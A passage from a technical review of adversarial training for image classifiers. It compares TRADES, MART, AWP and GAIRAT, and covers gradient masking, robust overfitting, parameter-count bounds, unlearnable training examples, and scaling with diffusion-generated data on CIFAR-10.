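| TRADES | 85.72% | 53.40% | 84.65% | 53.08% |
| MART | 84.17% | 51.10% | 84.17% | 51.10% |
| Plain training with AWP | 85.57% | 53.90% | 85.57% | 54.04% |
| MART with AWP | not included | not included | 84.43% | 54.23% |
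| TRADES with AWP | not included | not included | 85.36% | 56.17% |

The two papers agree within a point on every method they share. Their clean and robust accuracies for MART are identical to the last digit, so they probably come from the same model and are not independent confirmation. The robust accuracies in the DYNAT paper also match those in the LAS-AT and AdaGAT papers wherever the earlier sections quote them, so these three papers amount to one set of measurements.

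Changing the loss alone achieves little here. TRADES gains 1.7 points over plain adversarial training in one paper and 0.5 in the other, while MART loses between half a point and a point and a half. Wu and colleagues measured MART 2.5 points ahead of plain adversarial training under a 20-step PGD attack, but behind it under AutoAttack.

TRADES once had a much larger lead. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% accuracy for it under PGD with twenty steps, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues trained networks with both methods themselves, TRADES led by only 0.2 points under the same kind of attack. Much of the original lead therefore probably came from better training settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that the TRADES code and a later, stronger version of plain adversarial training differed in several such settings, including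 *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. Stopping plain adversarial training at the right moment also matched the gains from almost all earlier improvements, including TRADES.

The combination of TRADES and AWP stands out. It is 3.6 points more robust than plain adversarial training, with 0.7 points less clean accuracy. For each attack, Wu and colleagues took the best result from any stage of training, so all their figures are slightly optimistic, but the results varied by less than 0.4 points over five runs.

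The DYNAT paper includes plain training with AWP, which it labels "AWP", but leaves out the stronger combination of TRADES and AWP. This omission affects the ranking of the three families. The most robust DYNAT variant, which adds a guide to both TRADES and AWP, reaches 55.30% under AutoAttack. One network trained with TRADES and AWP reaches 56.17%, which is also 2.3 points above the best AdaGAT result for this design, although its clean accuracy is 0.9 points lower than the DYNAT variant's. Comparing a guide only with the weaker single-model methods makes it look more useful than it is.

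The ranking of the methods depends on the network and the dataset. On a ResNet-18, Liu and colleagues report accuracy under AutoAttack of 44.90% for plain adversarial training, 47.00% with AWP, 48.10% for TRADES and 48.40% for MART. MART ranks first here, though it was the weakest of the four on the large network. On CIFAR-100, their WideResNet is less robust with TRADES than with plain adversarial training, at 28.66% against 31.69% under twenty-step PGD.

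All the single-model methods in the table date from 2020 or earlier, and the AdaGAT paper was still using figures from the same set in 2025. The table shows only what these older losses could do, so a newer loss might get more out of one network.

### GAIRAT: robust to PGD, weak against AutoAttack

GAIRAT, the method that fell from first to last place between PGD and AutoAttack in the AdaGAT paper, changes how much each picture counts. As *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) sets out, it multiplies the loss on every attacked picture by a weight:

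$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i\, L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i), \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i = 1$$

The weight depends on how many PGD steps it takes to fool the network. A picture that fools the network after one step is probably close to a decision boundary and gets a large weight, while one that takes many steps gets a small weight. Early in training all the weights are 1, because the step counts mean little until the network has learned something.

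In the DYNAT paper, GAIRAT appears to help under PGD but does worse than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 trained with GAIRAT keeps 54.81% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps, almost six points more than after plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack it keeps 33.35%, nearly twelve points less than after plain adversarial training.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) exposed the weakness with a very small change to PGD. They multiplied the network's output scores by a positive constant before computing the loss, which alters the gradient but not the decisions. This cut the accuracy of a GAIRAT network trained only on CIFAR-10 from 55% to 44%. They concluded that the weighting biases the network towards certain pictures. MAIL, a later method designed to repair GAIRAT, recovers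 most of the lost accuracy. In the DYNAT paper, it reaches 44.22% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, still slightly below plain adversarial training.

TRADES can fail in a similar way, though less predictably. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random starts. One network had a robust accuracy of 24.41% under a ten-step PGD attack and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had a higher accuracy under PGD, 28.72%, but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Square Attack lowered this second network's accuracy far more than PGD did, which is a sign of misleading gradients.

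The researchers trace the failure to the KL term. Both the attack and the training use the difference between the network's own two outputs, so the network can lower its loss by making that difference hard to find with gradients. The risk depends heavily on the settings. With batches of 128 pictures and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten networks trained with a weight of 1 failed, as did all ten with a weight of 3, but only one of the ten with a weight of 6 did. A low weight preserves more clean accuracy, so the settings that look best under PGD are also the ones that most need testing with AutoAttack.

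## Why does training one small network stall?

On a ResNet-18, the best of the older losses reached 48.4% under AutoAttack, 3.5 points more than plain adversarial training. A ResNet-18 can evidently represent a more robust classifier than those losses produced, because the teachers listed in *MMARD* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) include a ResNet-18 with 51.53% under AutoAttack, whatever made it so robust. That is only a point and a half below the WideResNet-34-10 on the same list. Wang, Chen and colleagues, like other researchers who work on distillation, nevertheless blame the small size of such networks for the remaining shortfall.

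A small network might stall because it can't represent a robust classifier, or because training doesn't find the best one it can represent. A helper could fix only the second problem, since it adds no parameters to the small network.

### Small networks under strong attacks

An ordinary classifier has to put each training picture on the correct side of a boundary. A robust classifier has to do this for every permitted change to the picture as well, and these changes form a box around it. A straight line that separates two groups of points may cut through several of the boxes, in which case the boundary has to bend around them. This is why Mądry and colleagues expected robust classification to need larger networks.

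They tested the idea on MNIST, starting with a tiny network of three layers: one with 2 filters, one with 4 filters and one with 64 units. They kept doubling its size, and trained each version on unaltered pictures, on FGSM attacks and on PGD attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Small networks trained on PGD attacks ended up giving the same class for every picture, although networks of the same size could learn to classify unaltered digits accurately when trained on unaltered pictures. With ten classes, giving the same answer every time is right about 10% of the time, with or without an attack.

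Larger versions of the network did much better. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, used the published chart to place the turning point at about 200,000 parameters, where robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to 90%. Accuracy then climbs slowly to about 95% at 3 million parameters.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared only two sizes, a ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. The loss on attacked training pictures fell with size on both data sets. These experiments are good evidence that capacity matters, but they explain less about a ResNet-18, which learns a useful classifier on CIFAR-10 rather than collapsing to a constant answer, but performs worse than larger networks.

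### How many parameters does robustness need?

Bubeck and Sellke proved that a small model can't fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. With a constant of 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. A small constant therefore limits how much an attacker can change the output by making a small change to the input.

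Suppose there are n training examples with d input values each, and the model has p parameters. The labels contain random noise with variance σ², which nobody could predict from the inputs. If the model's mean squared error on the training set is at least ε below σ², then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; C\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where C stands for constants and logarithmic factors that the theorem leaves open. To fit the noise with a Lipschitz constant near 1, a model needs about nd parameters, d times as many as it needs to fit the data at all.

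The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1. It starts with one function chosen before the data are drawn. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs, a property called *isoperimetry*. Such a function is therefore very unlikely to produce +1 on many examples and −1 on many others. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of matching all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

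For this purpose, the functions that a model with p parameters can represent behave like a list of roughly e^p functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The probability that at least one function on the list fits the labels is then at most e^p · exp(−nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

Besides isoperimetry and noisy labels, the theorem requires that the weights not be extremely large. Later work tries to relax these conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to other distributions, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open.

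For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Dividing by ResNet-18's 11.2 million parameters and taking the square root gives 3.7. But the number of pixel values may be the wrong choice for d, because real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pictures. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 effective dimensions for ImageNet. The last column below also uses 40 for CIFAR-10, only as an illustration.

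| Network | Parameters | √(nd/p) for d = 3,072 | √(nd/p) for d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 2.3 million | 8.2 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 3.7 | 0.42 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 million | 1.8 | 0.21 |

Since C is unknown, only the ratios between the networks' bounds mean much. In any dimension, the lower bound is twice as high for ResNet-18 as for WideResNet-34-10, and four and a half times as high for MobileNet-V2. But a higher bound matters only if it rules out the smoothness a robust classifier needs. If we assume C is 1 and require a Lipschitz constant near 1, ResNet-18 is too small only when the effective dimension exceeds 224, and MobileNet-V2 only when it exceeds 46.

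Bubeck and Sellke tried a similar calculation on MNIST and called it highly speculative. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, their formula requires 1 to 10 million parameters, while the networks of Mądry and colleagues became robust between 200,000 and 3 million. This estimate is closer than that of the classical rule of one parameter per training example, but it is too imprecise to determine whether a ResNet-18 is big enough for CIFAR-10.

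The bound also concerns a somewhat different problem, since it applies to squared error and Euclidean distance, while the networks in this field classify images under an ℓ∞ budget. It relates smoothness to the fit on training data, not to robust accuracy on new images. It gives only a minimum number of parameters, and having more doesn't guarantee robustness. A WideResNet has far more parameters than a ResNet-18, but ordinary training still leaves it open to attack.

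The bound doesn't depend on how someone trained the network, so it applies to all three families. Bubeck and Sellke considered distillation specifically and found that a large original network improves the small one's trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size. So if a helper makes a ResNet-18 more robust, the bound can't be the reason training alone fell short. Any of the methods can avoid the bound by not fitting the noise in the labels, and Bubeck and Sellke mention stopping early as a way to do this.

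### Extra width can lower stability

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that wider networks aren't always more robust, though we would expect them to be if small networks lack capacity. Besides clean accuracy, they measured *perturbation stability*, the share of pictures for which the network keeps the same answer, right or wrong, under every permitted change.

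In one experiment, researchers trained 34-layer WideResNets of several widths on CIFAR-10 using TRADES with its usual weight of 6. Clean accuracy rose with width, but stability fell steadily. The network with a width factor of 5 was slightly more robust than the one with a factor of 10, which has roughly four times as many parameters.

This doesn't contradict Bubeck and Sellke, whose bound describes the smoothest function a network could represent, because training may find a much less smooth one. Wu, Chen and colleagues support their result with a theory of very wide networks, in which a wider network's output is more sensitive to small input changes when the TRADES weight stays the same.

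To fix this, they raise that weight for wider networks and report that doing so recovers the benefit of width. Researchers who tune the weight on a small network and reuse it on a large one will therefore underestimate how much size helps.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely hurts. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it can hurt in adversarial training, and named the problem *robust overfitting*. After a certain point, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training pictures but gets worse at resisting them on test pictures.

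The turning point usually comes soon after the trainer first lowers the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each weight update. In the CIFAR-10 experiment this happened after 100 passes through the data. Robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack briefly rose to 56.8%, then fell to 48.6% by the end. Rice and colleagues found similar losses elsewhere, including on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

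| Data set | Perturbation budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

TRADES also overfits. In Rice and colleagues' run, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually only made the decline smoother, and it reduced the best accuracy reached during training.

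In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) examined which test pictures a ResNet-18 loses robustness on during plain adversarial training. Between its best point and the end of training, the network lost robustness on 10.2% of the test set and gained it on 3.3%, a net loss of 6.9 points. It still classified over 95% of the lost pictures correctly without an attack, but smaller changes were now enough to make it misclassify them. Wu, Chen and colleagues also found that the decline comes mainly from falling stability and much less from errors on unaltered pictures.

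The simplest remedy is *early stopping*, which means keeping the weights from the best point in training. To find that point without using the test set, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training pictures and measured robust accuracy on those. For a ResNet-18 variant, the weights they chose had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best weights from the whole run. Early stopping therefore prevents nearly all the loss of robust accuracy that overfitting would cause.

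Other remedies did less on their own. *Cutout*, which blanks out a square in each training picture, left the same network with 51.2% robust accuracy at the end of training. *Mixup*, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, gave 50.9%, and stronger weight decay only 44.8%. The exception was adding 500,000 pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier, which, combined with early stopping, brought robust accuracy to 59.8%.

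Another remedy is *weight averaging*, which uses the same running average of weights that produces the soft labels in self-distillation, but makes it the final network. Lee and Chung say that weight averaging and early stopping help only partly. Early stopping, for example, prevents the decline, but a ResNet-18 at its best point still fails on almost half the test pictures.

Overfitting also does not distinguish small networks from large ones. Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of many widths and found a clear gap between the best and final accuracy at every width, though the best accuracy kept improving with size. They used plain adversarial training, so the fixed TRADES weight that limited the wide networks of Wu, Chen and colleagues was not a factor.

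There is some theoretical reason to hope that overfitting is avoidable. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that large enough networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the classes are well separated and the budget suits the data. Like Yang and colleagues' argument from separated classes, the proof shows only that such networks exist.

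Comparisons between methods therefore depend on when in training each one was measured. If a helper prevents overfitting, the network it helps may look eight points better than a single network trained to the end. Saving the single network's weights earlier could have gained most of those points.

### Pictures that a network keeps getting wrong

Early stopping avoids the damage from overfitting but doesn't explain it. Lee and Chung trace the damage to particular training pictures. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods (plain adversarial training, TRADES, and distillation from four robust teachers) with ten random starts each. They took every network at its best point and attacked all 50,000 training pictures with ten-step PGD. The pictures that all 60 networks got wrong form the *robustly unlearnable set* for that architecture.

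| Network | All 60 wrong | Share of training set | All 60 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% | 16,397 |

Lee and Chung report the same two totals for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, so one pair is probably a copying error. The trend doesn't depend on those totals, because the slightly shallower WideResNet-28-10 shows almost the same drop.

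Larger networks learn most of these pictures, so they can't be hopelessly mislabelled or unreadable. The set also grows with the strength of the attack. For ResNet-18, it contains 38 pictures at a budget of 2/255, 642 at 4/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. Lee and Chung conclude that classifying these pictures depends on robust features that a small network can't represent.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the counts support. Larger networks fit training data faster, so by its best point in training, a WideResNet may have memorised some pictures that a ResNet-18 hasn't yet. The number of pictures that all 60 networks get right also doesn't rise steadily with network size. Much of the difference is in a middle group of pictures, where success depends on the method or the random start.

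Of the 60 networks, 40 had a robust teacher, which matters for ranking the families. Both the distilled networks and those trained alone failed on the pictures in this set, so both share this limit. None of the 60 trained with a guide that learns alongside the target.

### How a few pictures can spoil the rest

Lee and Chung built a small mathematical model to explain why failing on 10% of the training pictures should make a network less robust on new ones. Each input consists of P patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. One patch carries the label y, which is +1 or −1, and the others contain only random noise. In a learnable example, the patch with the label is αy**u**, where **u** is a fixed direction and α is the strength of the signal. In an unlearnable example, it is αy**v**, where **v** is at right angles to **u**.

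The network has m filters, each a list of weights w_r. Its output is a sum of cubes, and the sign of the output is its answer:

$$f(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\langle w_r, x_p\rangle^3$$

Lee and Chung keep every filter at right angles to **v** throughout training, so the informative patch of an unlearnable example adds exactly zero to the network's output.

Training lowers the loss log(1 + e^(−yf)) on attacked examples. An example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(yf)), which is one half when the output is zero and less than 1% once the output reaches 5 with the correct sign. Training then goes through two phases.

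At first, all the learnable examples push the filters towards **u**. As the network learns this robust feature, its outputs on those examples grow in the correct direction, and the examples influence training less. If every example is learnable, further training changes the network little.

The network's output on the unlearnable examples is still near zero, so they keep about half their maximum influence. The network can't use **v** to reduce their loss, only the noise patches, which differ from one example to the next. The filters slowly line up with the noise in particular examples, until the network fits those examples by memorising their noise.

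The cube explains why this happens late. The slope of z³ is 3z², so a filter's response to a noise patch grows in proportion to its own square. Growing from 0.01 to 0.02 takes about as long as growing from 0.02 to a response a hundred times larger. The learnable signal grows in the same way but much sooner, because all the learnable examples push in one direction, while each noise patch belongs to a single example. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the ratio of the two times is

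$$\frac{\text{time to memorise noise}}{\text{time to learn the signal}} \approx N\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_n\sqrt{d}}\right)^3$$

where N is the number of examples and σₙ the standard deviation of the noise. In Lee and Chung's computer simulation, N was 200, α was 5, σₙ was 0.4 and d was 100, which gives a ratio of about 390. In such a model, robustness can look healthy for a long time before overfitting begins.

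The theorem for training without a teacher shows that, with high probability, the network learns **u** whether or not there are unlearnable examples. If there are none, its responses to noise stay as small as they were at the start, and its error under attack on new examples goes to zero. If there are a few, it memorises the noise of at least one of them, and its error under attack on new examples is at least close to one half, which is no better than guessing.

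This error concerns new *learnable* examples, whose feature the network has already learned. An attacker can still fool the network by adding a little of the memorised noise pattern, which outweighs the signal. The result fits the lost test pictures described earlier, which the network still recognised when they were unaltered but no longer when they were attacked. A companion theorem covers distillation, where a teacher can prevent this memorisation or cause it.

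The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- Lee and Chung impose the network's blindness to **v**. They don't derive it from the network's size, and a real ResNet-18 has no such built-in restriction.
- There are only two classes, each example has a single informative patch, and the rest is independent Gaussian noise.
- The dimension d must be at least about N². For 50,000 pictures that would be 2.5 billion values per patch, while a whole CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072.
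- The signal must be strong relative to the noise, and the perturbation budget must be too small to erase it.
- The number of unlearnable examples is tiny. It may grow only with the logarithm of d, while the measured share for ResNet-18 is 10%.
- The attack during training changes only the informative patch, but the attack in the final test may change any patch.

The last assumption looks suspicious because the training attack never alters the noise patches, which the final attack exploits. Lee and Chung restrict the training attack to show that the failure occurs even in an idealised setting. A better defence is that training with the same restricted attack works when every example is learnable, so the restriction can't cause the failure by itself. Still, a training attack on every patch might discourage the network from memorising noise.

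### Tests on real pictures

Lee and Chung tested whether a ResNet-18 learns anything useful from its unlearnable set on CIFAR-10. They shuffled the labels of those pictures and left all the others correct. By the end of plain adversarial training, the network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled pictures, which it could only do by memorising them. Robust accuracy on the test set rose and fell almost exactly as it did with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of equally many learnable pictures, test accuracy dropped sharply. The correct labels of the unlearnable pictures therefore seem to help a ResNet-18 no more than random ones.

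In another experiment, they started with only learnable pictures and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable pictures rose, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test pictures widened, and the network lost more robustness late in training. The simulation of the two-layer model had shown the same pattern.

This experiment is better evidence than the theorem alone, because it used real pictures and an ordinary ResNet-18 with no imposed blindness. The range of unlearnable pictures, 0 to 20%, also includes the 10.4% found in the full training set. But each unlearnable picture replaced a learnable one. At 20%, the network had a fifth fewer pictures to learn robust features from, which alone could lower its test accuracy. Removing the same number of learnable pictures without replacing them would show how much of the decline comes from memorised noise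 and how much from missing data.

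## Do more data and compute remove the limit?

If a shortage of pictures explains part of that decline, more pictures should help. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suspected that CIFAR-10 is too small. Their network correctly classified nearly all the attacked training pictures but only 47% of the attacked test pictures. It correctly classified 87% of the unaltered test pictures, so the problem was specific to attacks.

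### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues built a simple task in which they could prove such a shortage. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d input values:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\, d^{1/4}$$

Here θ is a fixed pattern that the learner doesn't know, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value, and c is a constant. A learner with a single example can multiply that example by its label and use the result as a template. To classify a new input, the learner multiplies each value by the matching template entry, adds up the products and takes the sign of the sum. With high probability this classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time.

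Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1, and σ is 5, so the noise in each value is five times the signal. The noise in the template and the new example mostly cancels, so the score of a new example with label +1 still averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, and mistakes are very rare.

An attacker who can change each value by 0.25 can push every value against the template, which lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute values of the template's entries. Those entries are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4.1, so the score drops by about 10,200 and the classifier is wrong about half the time. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the average size falls to about 1.5, the attack lowers the score by only 3,800, and the classifier almost always withstands it.

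With n examples, the noise in each template entry is σ/√n. To keep an attack of budget ε harmless, n must grow in proportion to ε²σ², which is ε²√d when the noise is as large as the task allows. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice, up to a constant, for budgets between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. For smaller budgets, one example is enough for robustness too.

They also prove that no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer examples. If θ is random, σ is a suitable constant times d^(1/4), and n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the average error under attack is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to one half. The bound covers every procedure that turns n examples into a classifier, including one that also trains a helper on the same examples. A teacher could avoid the bound only by learning from other data.

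Not all data behaves like this. In a second task, every input value is +1 or −1. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and a linear classifier again needs far more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of training digits that Schmidt and colleagues needed. Colour photographs can't be simplified in this way. A data shortage on CIFAR-10 is therefore plausible, but we can't determine from the theory whether 50,000 pictures are too few.

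### From unlabelled photographs to generated pictures

Extra pictures don't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. The stability part needs no labels, so unlabelled pictures can improve it. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to CIFAR-10. Its WideResNet-28-10 has 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench, compared with 56.17% for the slightly larger WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES and AWP on only the original pictures.

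From 2021, researchers replaced the extra photographs with pictures from a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then create new ones from pure noise. Rebuffi and colleagues used a million of these pictures in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), with labels from an ordinary, non-robust classifier. They give three conditions that together are enough for this to help: the classifier must be accurate enough, and the generator must produce realistic pictures often enough and rarely produce pictures that happen to fool the classifier. Gowal and colleagues, who used up to 100 million generated pictures in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), found that even unrealistic random pictures could improve robustness.

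Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same training procedure but used a better generator. They specified the class of each image to be generated, so the images came with labels. The table gives robust accuracies from RobustBench, which reports the lowest reliable figure known for each network. These figures are equal to AutoAttack's or at most 0.13 points lower.

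| Added pictures | ResNet-18 type | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.48% | – | 57.14% |
| Unlabelled photographs (Carmon) | – | 59.53% | – |
| 1 million generated (Rebuffi) | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated (Gowal) | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 or 50 million, better generator (Wang) | – | 67.31% | 70.69% |

The generators behind these CIFAR-10 results learned only from the original 50,000 training pictures. A generator and the classifier trained on its output are together one procedure applied to 50,000 examples, so by the logic of Schmidt and colleagues' proof, the generated pictures can't add information that the originals lacked. Yet the WideResNet-70-16 gained more than 13 points with them, so the original data set must have held enough information for at least 70% robust accuracy, which earlier training failed to extract.

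Part of the explanation is that generated pictures make long training worthwhile. Wang and colleagues report that they eliminate robust overfitting, in which robustness to attacks on new pictures falls as training continues. With a million generated pictures and 400 passes, the WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.35%. With 20 million and 2,400 passes, it reached 67.31%. Each pass covered 50,000 pictures, mostly generated ones, so the second run processed six times as many in total. Some of the gain credited to data therefore comes from extra compute that the generated pictures made useful.

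Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for simple data models that more examples can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) adds cases in which more data lowers a robust model's clean accuracy. Neither effect appears here. The clean accuracy of the WideResNet-70-16 rose from 85.29% without generated pictures to 93.25% with 50 million.

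### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further the same recipe could go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, and almost never showed a network the same picture twice. They also varied the quality of the pictures, which they measured by the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real pictures. Zero would be a perfect match. For perfect pictures, their fitted *scaling law* is

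$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures and L the TRADES loss on the test set. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, while the 0.48 stays. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\, L$$

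With the constant L at 0.48, the predicted accuracy ceiling is 89.8%, assuming an infinitely large network and unlimited perfect pictures. With the best generator in the study, which has an FID of 1.65, L rises to 0.56 and the ceiling falls to about 84%.

The largest network they trained, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, learned from 500 million generated pictures, 300 million of them distinct, mixed with original pictures. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. The formula gives about 74% under AutoAttack for this size and quality. It also implies that doubling both the network and the data would take four times the compute and add only about 1.5 percentage points.

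Training these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, against 6 × N × D for a language model. Much of the difference comes from convolution, which reuses each weight at many positions in the picture. Most of the rest comes from the ten-step attack, which makes each training step take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. The total for the WideResNet-94-16 is about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly seven times the total for the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues. At the chip speed Bartoldson and colleagues assume in their estimates, this would take about 39 days on a single top-end GPU, though real runs are slower.

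Earlier work used much of its compute inefficiently. According to the scaling laws, network size and the number of pictures should grow at about the same rate when the pictures are good, and Wang and colleagues used too large a network for their data. A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same compute, reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point more than their 267-million-parameter network.

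The ceiling is much less certain than these results. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs, so the prediction extends to roughly a billion times the compute of their largest run. A different formula fitted to the same kind of data has a constant term of 0.52, which would put the ceiling at 87%.

To find out why some error remains, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three team members classified these pictures and were right about 64% of the time on average, markedly less often than on the unaltered versions. If people classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid, meaning that the attack had destroyed the visible evidence for the label. In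 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

The usual assumption that a change of 8/255 doesn't alter the correct label therefore fails for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. This would limit a network trained with a helper as much as one trained without. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks, because three colleagues are a tiny sample. The attack also targeted the network, so 90.46% is only an upper estimate of how people would do against an attack designed for them.

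### What leads now

The WideResNet-94-16 was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list on 2 April 2026. Croce and colleagues' collection of downloadable models had the same top ten in the same order on 22 May. The newest of these ten entries date from 2024, so there may be better results that nobody has submitted.

The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the most robust model belongs to the second-place entry. *MeanSparse* (2024) takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. This raised the accuracy of the WideResNet-94-16 under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under an attack adapted to the operation, however, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's AutoAttack score. Another leading network rose from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack but fell to 68.94% under the adapted attack.

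All of the top ten entries build on adversarial training with generated pictures, and none of their descriptions mentions a robust teacher. Two entries combine a robust network with a second one, but only when classifying, not to train the target. The leaderboard doesn't systematically record helpers, so a missing note doesn't prove that none was used. LTD, the highest entry with "distillation" in its title, is 41st with 57.71%, but its rank is weak evidence against distillation because its description lists no generated pictures. A network from Wang and colleagues also leads RobustBench on CIFAR-100, with 42.66%.

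A diffusion model is literally a second network, so these targets didn't strictly train alone. But the generator supplies pictures with ordinary labels, and the target never learns to match a robust network's answers, which is what help means in AdaGAT's distillation family. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) move closer to distillation in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They add a term to the loss that pulls the target's internal features for an attacked picture towards a frozen diffusion model's features for the same picture without the attack. They report consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy, even when the same diffusion model had already generated the training pictures, so a helper may still add something that generated pictures don't.

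Still, single-model training on generated images has produced the highest scores on the leaderboard, almost 20 points above AdaGAT's 53.87%. The networks and data differ too much to compare the methods fairly, but these scores rule out the claim that single-model training is limited in principle. Any remaining limit must be on what it can achieve with a given network, data set or budget.

### Do small networks benefit?

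The ResNet-18 column in the table suggests that more data also helps networks small enough for a phone. With 100 million generated pictures, a ResNet-18 reaches 58.50%, six points above the best listed one trained on the original pictures alone. The two runs also differ in other ways, so data may not explain the whole gap. But 58.50% is also higher than the 57.14% of a WideResNet-70-16 that is over twenty times as large and was trained only on the original pictures.

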